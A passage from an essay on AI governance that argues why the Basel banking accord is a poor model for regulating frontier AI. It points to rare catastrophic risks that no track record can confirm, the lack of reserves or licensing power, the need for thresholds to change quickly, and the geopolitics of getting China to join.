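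### Where the comparison with AI fails

Banks have a long record of ordinary losses. The accord gave mortgages a low weight because they had "a very low record of loss in most countries". If a bank predicts that 1% of its 10,000 similar loans will default each year, it expects about 100 defaults, and a supervisor can soon see whether the estimate was far too low. A 1% annual chance that a frontier model causes a catastrophe would most likely produce no catastrophe for decades, so nobody could tell from the record whether the true figure was 0.1% or 5%. Hiring and triage tools are more like loans, because they make many decisions that somebody can check.

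If a bank misjudges its borrowers, its 8% capital can still cover the losses. A developer that misjudges a model has no similar reserve to undo the release of a pathogen, so an AI standard has to prevent more mistakes in advance.

When the Basel Committee set its capital rules in 1988, central banks and supervisors already examined banks' books, and a bank that lost its licence had to close. The Committee's members only needed to agree on what to measure and how much capital to require. Most countries have no comparable authority for AI, and even the EU's AI Office has only a small unit for evaluating models. Companies also need no general licence to develop AI, so a regulator can't stop them by revoking one.

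AI thresholds have to change faster than banking rules. Basel's trading rules are nearly 11 years old and still not in force in the United States. Training methods improve so quickly that a compute threshold would be badly out of date after such a delay. The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties by 16 months, which is short by Basel standards.

Finally, the countries that controlled the main financial centres wanted the first accord and could press others to join. Japan, the most important country they had to persuade, was an American ally whose banks needed access to New York and London. The United States has some similar power over AI, through its chips and its large market, but it has opposed central international control and also held up the last part of Basel III. China would be much harder to press than Japan was, because it has its own leading developers and a huge home market, and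 it sees American pressure over technology as an attempt to hold it back.
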